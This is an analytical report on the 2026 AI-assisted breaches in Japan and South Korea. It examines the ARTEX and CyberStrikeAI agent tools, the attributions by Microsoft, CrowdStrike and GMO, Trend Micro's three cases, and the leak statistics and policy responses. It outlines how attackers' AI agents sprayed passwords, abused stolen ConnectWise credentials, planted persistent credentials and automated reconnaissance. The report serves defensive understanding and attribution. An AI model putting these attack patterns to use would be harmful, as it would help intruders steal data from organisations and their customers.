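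Before GMO's post, Business+IT's *日本を襲う同時多発サイバー攻撃、背景に国家ぐるみの「AIサイバー攻撃工場」稼働か* (2026) had asked in its headline whether a state-run "AI cyberattack factory" was behind the Japanese breaches. Its introduction treated this as a rumour and acknowledged that the causes were still under investigation. Readers who remembered only the headline would have been ready to see a Chinese-made tool as the answer to its question. Coker's article on the Korean case was also inconsistent, with "Chinese hacker" in the headline and "Chinese-speaking" in the summary.

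GMO's findings support almost no part of the claim that Chinese AI hacked Japan, although a reader of several of these headlines could reasonably have concluded that it did. ARTEX is not an AI model, and the model that directed it in Japan is unknown. In Korea, the operator had used models from China and the United States. Someone also had to choose the targets and start the tool, and GMO did not identify that person's nationality, location or employer.

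### After 19 October

GMO had promised to report on its blog if it learned whether the attackers were hitting other countries. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so the question remained publicly unanswered.

Stan (2026), in *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack*, reported on 24 October that hackers had attacked trading servers in another part of the GMO group, demanded money and threatened more than 70 brokers. GMO refused to pay. 24matins (2026), in *GMO Internet appelle ses clients à la prudence après une intrusion*, reported that up to 27,000 servers might have been affected and that nobody had confirmed a link with ARTEX. Providing servers to traders made the group an obvious target for extortion, so the timing alone doesn't show that the attack was revenge for the post of 19 October.

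Other investigators soon found far more servers than GMO had. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reported on 15 November that a Japanese-led inquiry had identified about 1,000 servers suspected of supporting AI-driven attacks. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX, which appeared to search for weaknesses and try to steal configuration files. JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of the servers.

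EconoTimes' *Japan-Led Probe Flags 1,000 Servers as Suspected AI Attack Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the suspected attacks targeted websites around the world. If the suspicion is correct, attacks of this kind were not confined to Japan and South Korea, although the operators of GMO's seven servers may have attacked only those two countries. Those seven would be less than 1% of the 1,000, if the inquiry counted them.

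## Microsoft's report of a different group using ARTEX

On 21 October, two days after GMO's post, Microsoft described another attacker using ARTEX. *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes an attack on the software company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft says the group was using ARTEX by September, so it had the tool at about the time of the Korean bank breaches and while Japanese companies were announcing leaks.

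### One set of credentials, many customers

ConnectWise makes software for managing other businesses' computers. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' data from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online email and office service. To do this, it needs standing permission to enter each customer's tenant, the area of Microsoft 365 that holds one organisation's accounts and files. The product signs in with its own credentials, so no employee has to type a password. Anyone who steals those credentials can try to enter every tenant that has given the product access.

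Storm-0940 began by guessing passwords. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group tried to sign in to 327 accounts at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October. All of its more than 151,000 attempts failed. Greig adds that nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, which a service imposes after too many wrong guesses. A locked account normally refuses even the right password, so only around 3,000 of the attempts could have worked.

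On 15 October, reports emerged that someone was abusing the ConnectWise credentials. Neither Greig nor IntelFusions explains how Storm-0940 obtained them. With them, it could sign in to customers' tenants as the backup product. In some tenants, the group's agents then explored the user directory, changed privileged roles and added new credentials to applications. The new credentials could let the group return even after a customer disconnected ConnectWise.

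### How many organisations did it get into?

Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, but accounts differ on what happened there. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins, while the FBI says that the compromise "enabled access" to the tenants. The FBI's stronger wording probably doesn't reflect a separate count, because the FBI gives the same reference for this figure as for Microsoft's published finding that some intrusions took less than three hours.

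Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the group read or stole anything.

There is no public number for privileged access either. Greig quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the targeting failed but Storm-0940 gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". That statement appears to cover the whole campaign since September, which had hundreds of targets, so it can't be used to calculate a share of the 2,250. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

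It is also unclear what the often-quoted rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute covers. Microsoft gave it for the 2,250 tenants, but Kapko gives 2,900 a minute as the peak rate of failed password guessing at eight organisations. The two rates may happen to be equal, or Microsoft may have combined figures from different stages of the attack.

### What ARTEX did

Microsoft says that ARTEX sped up scanning, password guessing and the use of stolen application credentials in customers' tenants. It is less clear whether ARTEX helped to steal those credentials. AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that the group used the tool to compromise ConnectWise itself. IntelFusions describes the group using ARTEX in customers' tenants only after gaining control of the ConnectWise applications.

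The October coverage doesn't explain how Microsoft recognised ARTEX, but Microsoft gave general advice on identifying the tool a month later. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports that the programs built into ARTEX sometimes leave distinctive traces, which attackers can change. According to Microsoft, the most reliable sign is a wide variety of requests in a short time, with quick variations on whatever has just failed. A renamed copy or a rival tool could behave similarly. If Microsoft had only victims' logs, its identification of ARTEX would be less secure than CrowdStrike's in the Korean case, which came from the attacker's own files.

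### Who is Storm-0940?

Microsoft uses temporary "Storm" names for groups it is still identifying, and gives them permanent names later. According to IntelFusions, Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, has no known aliases from other security firms and steals data from organisations in many industries. It usually gets in by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts, or by exploiting programs exposed to the internet. It then adds credentials to applications the victim already trusts and uses them to collect email. The ConnectWise attack fits these methods well, though other attackers use them too.

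The best public evidence for Microsoft's conclusion is a server address. On 16 October, ConnectWise shared an address from its own investigation, and it was the same as that of the machine Microsoft had already seen guessing passwords. Two unrelated attackers are unlikely to have used the same rented machine within days of each other, so the match is good evidence that one operator was behind both the guessing and the ConnectWise attack. It doesn't explain why Microsoft believes this operator is the group it has followed since 2021, or why it believes the group serves China.

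*China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) quotes a passage in which Microsoft "assesses" that Storm-0940 was responsible. This is a judgement, and Microsoft doesn't give a confidence level for it in that passage, whereas CrowdStrike rated its findings on the Korean banks as high or moderate confidence. ConnectWise's chief executive said that a China state-aligned group "appears" to have been responsible, citing Microsoft's analysis and ConnectWise's own evidence.

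"State-aligned" suggests that a group's activity serves a government's interests, but doesn't establish that the government employs or directs the group. Microsoft's title uses the firmer term "nation-state campaign". The summary of Arghire (2026), *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, likewise uses "state-sponsored hackers".

The security firm Wiz found related activity. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) describes an ARTEX user who spent October attacking the login pages of software companies, mostly without success. Wiz published five addresses, three of which Microsoft attributes to Storm-0940. In October, IntelFusions reported only an overlap with the group. By 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) had attributed the attempts to Storm-0940 itself in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*. Wiz's work supports the view that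 the group, or someone sharing its servers, was targeting more software suppliers, but it is not independent evidence of a link to the Chinese state.

### Comparison with the Korean and Japanese attacks

| | South Korean banks | Japanese companies | Storm-0940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Banks and other lenders | Gift, retail and e-commerce companies, among others | Hundreds of organisations worldwide, and ConnectWise's customers |
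| Way in | Poorly protected side systems | GMO did not publish it | Stolen application credentials |
| Servers | A main server in Hong Kong and at least one other | One with ARTEX and six others, addresses withheld | Several neighbouring addresses, published |
| Apparent aim | Money | Unclear, possibly data or points to resell | Data theft |
| Source | CrowdStrike | GMO | Microsoft |

Storm-0940 and the Korean attacker look like different operators. Storm-0940 targeted trusted software suppliers and large numbers of cloud customers, while the Korean attacker copied loan applicants' details and then asked an AI agent where to sell them. Their choice of industries is weaker evidence that they are different, because Storm-0940 had also targeted financial companies since September.

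A study by the security firm Zscaler, summarised in IntelFusions' article on ConnectWise, gives more detail on the Korean attacker. The operator's prompts ran from 4 August to 4 October and mentioned targets in 19 countries and territories. The workspace contained OpenAI's coding agent Codex as well as the tools CrowdStrike had found. DeepSeek made the first attempt on a target, and the operator told GLM to look for gaps in DeepSeek's work.

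This weakens GMO's idea that each campaign concentrates on one country. The attacker of the Korean banks was evidently interested in many countries, although a mention in a prompt doesn't mean that an attack followed. IntelFusions' summary doesn't list the 19 countries, so it's unclear whether Japan was one of them. If it was, the case for a link between the Korean and Japanese breaches would be somewhat stronger than GMO's post made it.

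Storm-0940 is harder to compare with the attackers in Japan because GMO published so little. Based on the dates, the two could be the same operator. But a group that steals data for a government has little obvious reason to target digital gift companies, which were among the main targets of three of the six additional servers GMO reported.

A more specific similarity is that both cases involved checking whether a site lets one customer reach another's records. Wiz saw the agent register an account at a software company and immediately ask for another company's data. In Japan, Cyber Security Cloud had seen an attacker log in with their own account and look for other users' loyalty points. Professional testers routinely run this check too, so an agent built for penetration testing would be expected to try it whoever was running it. The similarity is therefore poor evidence of a shared operator.

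According to IntelFusions, Microsoft does not link Storm-0940 to the Korean operator. The FBI lists the Korean and ConnectWise attacks as two campaigns and gives a financial motive only for the Korean one. News reports often mention all three cases together because they all involve ARTEX. Greig, for example, writes of attacks on "South Korean and Japanese financial institutions", although finance was a main target for only one of GMO's six additional servers.

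### Other reported users

The group CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA is the best documented of the other groups. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda ARTEX AI Campaign* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike traced the group's attacks, which began on 17 October, to a single ARTEX controller. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents and 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy. CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government or a victim.

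The number of successful attacks depends on the standard of proof. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) gives about 140 compromised targets, based on CrowdStrike's figure of 70% of roughly 200. That figure includes cases in which the firm had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) counts nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in. Nine is the safer figure for proven intrusions, but the true number could be much higher.

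VAPOR PANDA and Storm-0940 may be the same group, since security firms name attackers independently and one group often has several names. The German site KIberblick (2026), in *ARTEX: Spionage mit KI-Agenten auf DeepSeek*, reports that VAPOR PANDA, like Storm-0940, has been active since 2021. It has usually targeted governments, think tanks and the energy sector, all of which Storm-0940 also attacked. Kapko describes the two campaigns as separate, but one group can run separate campaigns. These similarities are only a reason to be cautious when counting ARTEX's users.

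Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (November 2026) describes Storm-3358, a financially motivated group that began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. The group superficially resembles the attacker who targeted South Korean banks, but that attacker was already active in August, and Microsoft places Storm-3358 in Cambodia and says it mainly attacks Southeast Asia.

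Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) covers the unnamed attackers who searched GitHub for passwords and keys. They wanted application credentials, which they then used to act inside the owners' systems. Storm-0940 had done much the same with ConnectWise's credentials, so even the use of both ARTEX and application credentials in an attack doesn't point to one group.

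On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups as users. Two were Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. The others were Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, which Microsoft places in China, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, which it places in North Korea. Salt Typhoon got the most press coverage because US officials blame it for breaches of at least nine American telecoms companies in 2024. However, Robinson's *Microsoft lists Salt Typhoon among ARTEX users* (2026) found no campaign, victim or date for either Salt Typhoon's or Crystal Typhoon's use of ARTEX, so Microsoft's statement is the only evidence that these two groups use it.

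Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) also mentions ARTEX-linked campaigns against Indian financial institutions, the British domain registrar 123 Reg and the European Commission. It doesn't say who was behind them.

### Many operators, or a common source?

These reports make the use of ARTEX a poor clue to an attacker's identity. If the groups are distinct, at least four operators had used it by the end of October: the one in the Korean case, Storm-0940, VAPOR PANDA and Storm-3358. Two wanted money and two apparently wanted secrets. In terms of the previous section's invented example, the share of other attackers with the tool was no longer small. Using a Chinese-made tool also doesn't imply that an attacker is Chinese, since Microsoft's list includes two North Korean groups and one based in Cambodia.

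The campaigns could still have a common source. They happened within a few months of each other, and several of the operators appear to be Chinese or to speak Chinese. The groups might share members, or a single supplier might provide them with servers, stolen passwords or a ready-made version of ARTEX. Sasaki's account of espionage campaigns shared by several parties makes this more plausible.

One possible supplier is ThreatBook, the Chinese security company that discontinued CyberStrikeAI's open-source version. According to Robinson, ThreatBook says ARTEX began as a personal project of one of its product leads. On 16 October the company announced a paid edition, ARTEX Pro, and it says its platform works only within limits customers have authorised. By then, Storm-0940 and the Korean operator had been using ARTEX for weeks. They could have obtained the free version, although it isn't clear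 when the first customer received the paid one. Robinson found no published evidence of how any of the state groups obtained the tool, and Microsoft does not connect ThreatBook's product with any of the six groups it named.

To show that the two campaigns had a common supplier, investigators would need the kind of evidence that could link GMO's seven servers, such as a shared private modification or customer account. Showing a common operator would take more evidence, perhaps data stolen in one campaign and found in files from the other. Investigators in South Korea and Japan can at least search their logs for the Storm-0940 addresses that Wiz published. A match from the same days would be a serious lead, but finding none would mean little because ARTEX users change addresses quickly.

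## How much of the Japanese attacks AI carried out

Four days after GMO's post, Trend Micro researchers Joseph C Chen and Bakuei Matsukawa published a study of how attackers were using AI against Japanese organisations. They examined three sets of attack servers. In the first, AI agents handled the whole process; in the second, people planned the attacks with some help from AI; and in the third, the only traces of AI were in the attacker's tools. Trend Micro concluded that attackers were using AI against Japan, though in very different ways, and that they still got in through outdated systems and faulty settings.

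### Three attackers and three uses of AI

Each set of servers was a complete working environment, with attack tools, scripts, target lists, results and command histories. The command histories are particularly useful for judging AI's role because they may show whether a person or a program entered the commands.

The details in this table come from The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

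| | Agent platform | Human planner with AI help | AI-assisted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro's label | Case A | Case B | Case C |
| Period | A short time in October 2026 | 24 days in August and September 2026 | At least six campaigns, January to October 2026 |
| AI's part | The workflow from scanning to reporting | Faster planning and tool-making | Help with writing tools and scripts |
| Targets | At least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan | AI services and a server for digital maps, among others | VPN devices, other network equipment and WebLogic servers |
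| Reported result | A report on each organisation's weaknesses | Stolen land and business records, passwords and email | No total for successful break-ins |

The attacker with the agent platform used CyberStrikeAI, the open-source rival of ARTEX, and divided the work among 44 agents. The platform could also produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese. A foreign attacker would once have needed someone who wrote Japanese well to make them.

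The strongest sign of automation is that the platform produced a report in the same format for each of the 19 organisations, with an index of the evidence. Chen and Matsukawa took these reports to be the output of a structured process rather than an operator's notes. Their reading is convincing for the testing and reporting, but a person may still have chosen the targets or approved the riskier steps. The use of 44 agents doesn't settle this, because an operator can interrupt that many as easily as a single agent.

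According to The Hacker News, the 19 organisations underwent "validation activity", meaning the platform checked whether suspected weaknesses were real, so not all 19 are proven breaches. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) refers in its headline to automation from reconnaissance to information theft. This describes the range of work the attacker had automated, but a reader could easily take it to mean that all the organisations lost data.

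In the human-led case, the attacker is confirmed to have stolen data, including land and business records, Windows credentials and email. The attacker got into a digital map server that was open to the internet and still had its default login details. Trying a default password does not require AI, though AI may have shortened the planning.

This attacker also targeted companies' AI services, apparently to get large amounts of capacity for inference (running a trained model to produce answers) cheaply. An attacker could use stolen capacity to run more agents or resell it, though The Hacker News doesn't report which was intended. Some organisations may therefore attract attackers because of the computing they pay for, even if they hold little personal data.

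In the case with AI-assisted tools, the operator was experienced and had established ways to automate the work and track evidence. The campaigns began in January, more than six months before ARTEX was available, and relied on published vulnerabilities, management functions and credentials left in configuration files. This operator could probably have run much the same campaigns without AI. Programmers of all kinds now use language models, so traces of AI in a script are weak evidence that AI had any part in the attack itself.

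All three cases involved AI in some way, but AI carried out most of the steps only in the agent platform case. Many of the autumn's headlines didn't make clear whether AI had carried out most of an attack or only played some part in it.

### The limits of three cases

Chen and Matsukawa found no evidence that the three cases had the same operator, and did not establish which AI models the attackers used or the attacks' full geographic extent. The platform's operator had also targeted Taiwan and Hong Kong, and the lists of WebLogic servers in the case with AI-assisted tools included servers at organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia.

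TECH+ notes Chinese-language features in all three cases. These features are a reason to look for a connection, but three unrelated Chinese speakers would leave them too. In the CyberStrikeAI case, some of the Chinese text may have come with the software, as it does with ARTEX.

The three cases cannot be used to estimate AI's share of attacks on Japan. The researchers could study these environments because the attackers had left them exposed, and more careful attackers may use AI differently. An agent platform may also be easier to find than an ordinary rented server, because its control panel can be visible from the internet. If so, a search for exposed servers would make AI-run attacks look more common than they are.

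### Were any of them among GMO's seven servers?

According to The Hacker News, Trend Micro described the three cases as distinct from the published ARTEX attacks on South Korea and Japan. If so, none of them involved the server where GMO found ARTEX. But GMO also reported six other servers without naming their tools or publishing their addresses, so one of Trend Micro's cases could still involve one of those.

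The case with AI-assisted tools is a poor match because its target lists covered several continents, while GMO said the six servers it investigated were aimed almost entirely at Japanese companies. The human-led case isn't an obvious match either, since GMO didn't list AI services or mapping among the main industries. The agent platform is the best candidate because at least 16 of its 19 identifiable targets were in Japan and its operator was active in the same month as GMO's investigation. But many attackers could fit that description, and only comparing addresses or full target lists would confirm or rule out a match.

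Estimates of the number of attackers depend on whether GMO's and Trend Micro's findings overlap. If they don't, the two companies found ten separate sets of attack infrastructure used against Japan within about a week. If they do, part of Trend Micro's study describes in more detail what GMO had already found.

### The jump in website leaks from July

Trend Micro's servers show how three attackers worked, but not how much attacks had increased. The best public figures on that increase come from the joint analysis that prompted talk of an "abnormal" situation in early October, *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について* (Sejiyama, 2026). Yutaka Sejiyama of the technology company Macnica wrote it with information from two security firms, ITOCHU Cyber & Intelligence and Secure Sky Technology. Its data cover leaks of personal information through Japanese organisations' websites and other web systems, announced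 between January 2024 and 6 October 2026.

| Period | Announced cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62 | 5.2 |
| 2025 | 84 | 7.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 38 | 6.3 |
| 1 July to 6 October 2026 | 81 | About 25 |

Sejiyama gives the two annual totals and counts 119 cases so far in 2026, 81 of them since July. The other figures are calculated from these. The monthly average in the first half of 2026 was slightly below 2025's. Since July, it has been about four times as high.

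Trend Micro's broader count of security incidents, by contrast, was already well above its 2025 average in the first half of the year. It includes ransomware and other attacks that Sejiyama leaves out. Website leaks therefore seem to have increased later and much more suddenly than other incidents.

ARTEX probably didn't start this increase. Sejiyama began to notice something odd around July, and the tool was not public until July 26. Victims also need time to discover and announce a leak. Other AI tools could have contributed. According to The Hacker News, attackers had used CyberStrikeAI in an earlier campaign against FortiGate firewalls.

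### How Sejiyama counted the leaks

Sejiyama counts a breach at a shared supplier once, even if several companies report it, so the jump since July is not just the result of many clients announcing one supplier's breach. This addresses one of the problems Toshio Nawa raised about the wave of announcements.

Sejiyama counts cases by the date they were announced, so the method doesn't correct for late discovery. A fourfold rise seems too large for late discoveries to explain fully, but the data can't show how much of it they explain.

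Sejiyama also leaves out cases that appear to be the work of different attackers, including ransomware, a phishing campaign against hotels' booking systems, and attempts to enter customers' accounts with passwords leaked from other services. The list therefore depends partly on a judgement about which cases belong together. That is reasonable for tracking a suspected pattern, but similarities among the cases are poor evidence of a common attacker, because cases had to be similar to be included. Someone who has noticed a pattern may also recognise it more readily in new cases than in old ones.

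Website attackers used to focus on online shops and credit card numbers. According to Sejiyama, recent leaks had also come from systems for searching a library's catalogue, reserving seats on a sightseeing train, booking a university's seminar house, and refunding event tickets.

Few thieves would spend days studying a library catalogue by hand, so one would expect this variety of targets if finding weak sites had become much easier. The variety doesn't prove that AI made it easier. An ordinary script that searched for one common flaw could also find libraries and railways, and online shops may have improved their defences enough that thieves went elsewhere.

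The Japanese security company LAC runs an emergency centre that helps organisations during attacks, so its case figures don't depend on public announcements. LAC reported in *国内で相次ぐWebシステムからの情報漏えい* (2026) that intrusions into servers made up a much larger share of the centre's cases than before. Mimura (2026), in *国内Web・アプリの情報漏えい公表119件、約7割が7月以降*, wrote that the share had reached 52% of call-outs. LAC didn't consider the situation since July temporary.

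LAC's figure supports the view that more companies were actually having their servers broken into. But it is a share, so it would also rise if calls about other kinds of attack fell. LAC's post gives the same totals as Sejiyama's, 119 and 81, but these are not an independent count.

A government paper of 26 October also reported a large increase in leaks in 2026, including leaks of a million records or more, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026). The increase in very large leaks is harder to attribute to companies becoming more willing to announce small incidents. However, none of these figures separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

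### The practitioners' dispute

Japanese specialists disagreed about how far AI explained the breaches. The technology site @IT interviewed several of them between 6 and 9 October and published their answers on 27 October in Tabuchi's article on the "real cause" of the breaches. The article opens with GMO's discovery of ARTEX, but the interviews took place at least ten days before GMO announced it, so the specialists were not responding to it.

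Takayuki Sugiura made the strongest claim for AI, saying that agents had become better than ordinary security engineers at breaking into systems. Sen Ueno warned that blaming AI for Japan's losses would distract people from the real cause. Hiroshi Kawaguchi thought attackers had probably used AI, but he put more blame on long-standing flaws and said the victims had been lucky until then. Motoki Nishio pointed to the earlier sale of login details for almost all of the affected companies. Another specialist, speaking anonymously, said basic protection didn't have to cost money.

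Sugiura's and Ueno's claims are largely compatible, because Sugiura was talking about what agents can do and Ueno about what companies should fix. An agent may be better than most engineers at finding basic security flaws, but companies should still have fixed them.

Kawaguchi's answer combines both views. Flaws that had existed for years can't by themselves explain why leaks jumped in July, so something else must have changed, plausibly the cost and speed of attacks. But faster attacks don't explain why one company lost its data and a similar one didn't, so an investigator still has to look at the flaws.

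In the attack that Cyber Security Cloud traced through 326 addresses, the attacker behaved like an AI agent but began with SQL injection, an old technique. Sugiura could reasonably cite this case as evidence of the attacker's ability, and Ueno could cite it as evidence of the website's poor defences.

Trend Micro reached a similar view two weeks later. According to The Hacker News, its researchers compared AI to extra staff for the attackers, who were still "looking for unlocked doors" but could now try thousands at once.

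### Where the views really conflict

Specialists still differ on whether ordinary precautions are enough. Two weeks after GMO's report, Masakatsu Morii argued in INTERNET Watch that AI was a threat, but hardly a major one if organisations dealt properly with their vulnerabilities.

Morii's argument depends on how quickly organisations can respond. Suppose a company installs security updates once a month, and attackers used to take about six weeks to reach a company of its size after a flaw became public. Monthly updates were enough then. If agents now get there in a week, the same schedule leaves the company exposed for up to three weeks, even though the flaw and the update are the same as before.

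Some old flaws are also unknown. GMO had reported in mid-October that attackers were using AI to find weaknesses in software versions that public warnings didn't list. GMO didn't report how common this was, but if it is common, Morii's advice to deal with known vulnerabilities would prevent many breaches but miss a growing number of others.

If Sugiura is right that an agent finds more flaws than an ordinary engineer, a system that has passed an engineer's security test could still fail against an attacker's agent. Companies could have an agent test the system first. That would protect them from flaws that nobody has listed, but it wouldn't help much against an intruder who already has a working password.

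Toshio Nawa told Tabuchi's publication that companies should watch what users do after logging in, particularly how much data they retrieve, and not just whether the login succeeded. A limit on bulk downloads works the same way whether the user is an employee, a thief who bought a password or an AI agent. Nawa also recommended deleting data left with former contractors and in systems no longer in use, since a company that checks only its current systems will miss that data.

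### How much do stolen passwords explain?

Nishio's observation is not conclusive without a comparison with companies that were not breached. Large companies have so many employees and customers that some of their passwords may be on sale at any given time.

Almost all the victims had login details on sale, but how well such sales predict a breach also depends on how many other companies had details on sale. As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 1,000 comparable companies suffer a breach, and login details for 19 of those 20 were on sale shortly beforehand. If details for 900 of the 1,000 companies were on sale, about 2.1% of those companies suffered a breach, compared with 1% of the others, so the sales would do little to predict who became a victim. If details for only 200 companies were on sale, the rates would be 9.5% and about 0.1%, and stolen passwords would be a very strong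 lead.

Sejiyama left attacks that tried leaked passwords on ordinary users' accounts out of the count, so they can't explain the jump. Passwords belonging to employees, administrators or suppliers could still explain it, because they may let an intruder reach the whole customer database.

An attack can involve both AI and stolen passwords. An AI agent can test a long list of bought passwords and then explore the systems that the working ones open. Investigators would have to establish how the intruder first got in and, separately, who or what carried out the later steps.

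### Measuring speed and skill separately

AI could have increased the number of breaches by letting attackers try more sites or by letting them succeed at more of the sites they try. A simple formula separates the two:

number of breaches = number of sites attacked × share of attacked sites breached

A fourfold rise in announced leaks, like Sejiyama's, can't show whether attackers became faster or more skilful. Suppose they used to try 1,000 Japanese sites a month and get into 1% of them, which makes ten breaches. They could reach 40 by trying 4,000 sites a month at the same success rate, or by still trying 1,000 but getting into 4%.

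Firms that filter traffic for many websites see failed attacks as well as successful ones, so they could supply the missing number by reporting how many of their customers' sites attackers had seriously probed each month since early 2025. They would have to follow the same group of sites throughout to avoid counting new customers as new attacks. They would also have to count campaigns instead of IP addresses, or they would count a single attacker with 326 addresses as 326 attackers.

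The success rate is harder to interpret, because attackers who try more sites also reach better defended ones, so their success rate may stay the same or even fall while their skill improves. To help with this, researchers could set up decoy websites with a fixed set of weaknesses, some well known and others that an intruder can exploit only by combining several steps, and leave them unchanged for a year. If AI had only made attackers faster, the decoys would receive more attacks, but intruders would succeed against much the same weaknesses. If AI had also made them more skilful, more of them would exploit the difficult weaknesses.

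Capable attackers may recognise and avoid decoys, so researchers would also want to compare the results with real breaches. For each breach, investigators could record the date of the intrusion, how the attackers got in, how long the flaw had been public, and any evidence of an AI agent. They could sort that evidence into Trend Micro's three categories, with a fourth for cases in which nobody can tell. If AI mainly made attackers faster, the number of breaches would rise and flaws would be used sooner after publication, while the mix of entry methods would stay about the same. If AI made attackers more skilful, a growing share of breaches would come through flaws that nobody had listed.

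A single company can't assemble such a record, and breach notices don't help much. Sejiyama complained that they typically mention unauthorised access and the number of leaked records, but not the details another organisation would need to check its own systems. Kawaguchi hoped that the National Cybersecurity Office, JPCERT/CC and Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency would gather those details and share what the autumn's cases had in common.

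Sugiura's claim about ability is the easiest to test, because it doesn't require real victims. Engineers and agents could attack the same practice systems for the same length of time and be scored on the number and difficulty of the flaws they found. The engineers would have to be typical of the profession, since Sugiura compared agents with ordinary engineers, not the best ones. Even a clear win for the agents would not show that they had caused the Japanese breaches.

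Researchers could use the servers that the Japanese-led inquiry identified by mid-November to track the volume of attacks, but a count of servers doesn't measure how many attacks succeed or how difficult they were. The analyst Ken Sajo told The Straits Times that AI attacks were still at an early stage and that more sophisticated ones would become more common. If Sajo is right, intruders should begin to exploit the difficult weaknesses on unchanged decoys, even in months when the number of attacks stays level.

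## How governments, police and AI companies responded

South Korea responded mainly by changing policy, rather than by confirming technical findings or blaming anyone for the attacks. It ordered security checks at about 580 financial firms and planned to relax a strict rule on their networks. In mid-October, its regulators were still investigating whether AI had played a part in the breaches. Japanese ministers began to respond more than a week before GMO reported finding ARTEX, so their early statements are not confirmation of its report.

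### The president and the police

President Lee Jae Myung ordered a thorough investigation on 4 October, as Lee Hyo-jin reported in *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks* (2026). Two days later the president told the cabinet that some of the attacks showed signs of AI use and that people without special skills could now hack easily. He told ministries to check the state's core systems as well as private companies, and to speed up the development of AI for cyber defence. Moon Jang-won (2026) quotes the speech at length in *李 "금융권 해킹, 피해 최소화에 필요 인력 자원 신속·집중 투입"*, and the quoted remarks don't mention ARTEX, a suspect or a foreign country.

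On the same day, Smalley, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that other officials believed the attackers had used ARTEX. This went further than what the regulators said publicly eight days later. CrowdStrike published its evidence the day after Smalley's report, so the officials may have been relying on little more than the control panel title that the Korean press had already printed.

The police opened a preliminary inquiry on 1 October and a formal one on 6 October into suspected offences under the law on information and communications networks. They gave the case to the national police's cyberterror unit, according to *경찰, 금융권 해킹 정식 수사* (Im, 2026). On 9 October they added 15 specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation to the original 28 investigators. *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) reports that the police rejected criticism of a slow start, saying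 they had begun collecting logs the day the first news reports appeared.

It was unclear how long the police would keep the case. A new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency had opened on 2 October, and its head can demand a serious case from another force at any stage. The police asked the Financial Services Commission (FSC) whether the breached systems counted as electronic financial infrastructure, because an attack on such infrastructure could fall under the new agency's remit. It isn't obvious whether a lookup service like Shinhan's, which didn't move money, counts. The police said transferring the case would cause no gap or delay, but a new team would have to learn a complicated case.

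None of this assigned blame, and the police cautioned that the addresses they had found could not show where the attacker was, according to Lee Hyo-jin's report of 8 October.

### Pressure on the banks' managers

The regulators could do little about an unidentified attacker but had a lot of power over the victims. On 4 October the FSC told financial firms to close unnecessary outside connections and check for ways users could bypass authentication. It also issued a 12-point self-assessment, as The Straits Times reported, but the breaches continued.

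FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon admitted to parliament on 8 October that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". Government figures show that reported cyber incidents rose 20% from a year earlier to 1,236 in the first half of 2026. Ransomware and attacks that flood a service with traffic rose sharply, but server hacking cases fell, so the figures gave no clear warning of attacks like those on the banks.

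At a second emergency meeting on 14 October, the FSC considered making chief executives more liable for breaches. A senior FSC official said regulators had already demanded full checks several times, including after a leak at Lotte Card and the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model (Park Mun-su, *16개사 10만건 정보 유출에 CEO 책임 강화 검토*, 2026). Parliament summoned the heads of the five largest banks to a hearing on 19 October, the day of GMO's post. The head of the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) promised thorough investigations that day (The Korea Herald, *FSS chief vows stronger cybersecurity after data breaches*, 2026).

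The most detailed measures came on 5 November, when the FSC had counted 40 incidents at 37 firms. *'금융권 47.3만건 유출'* (Cho, 2026) reports that the authorities wanted checks of all registered systems finished by the end of November and of unregistered ones by the end of December. The second deadline may be more important. Nobody is likely to have updated an unregistered system, and the chairman said that many of the intruders had come in through neglected systems at the edges of a firm's network (Do, 2026, *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"*).

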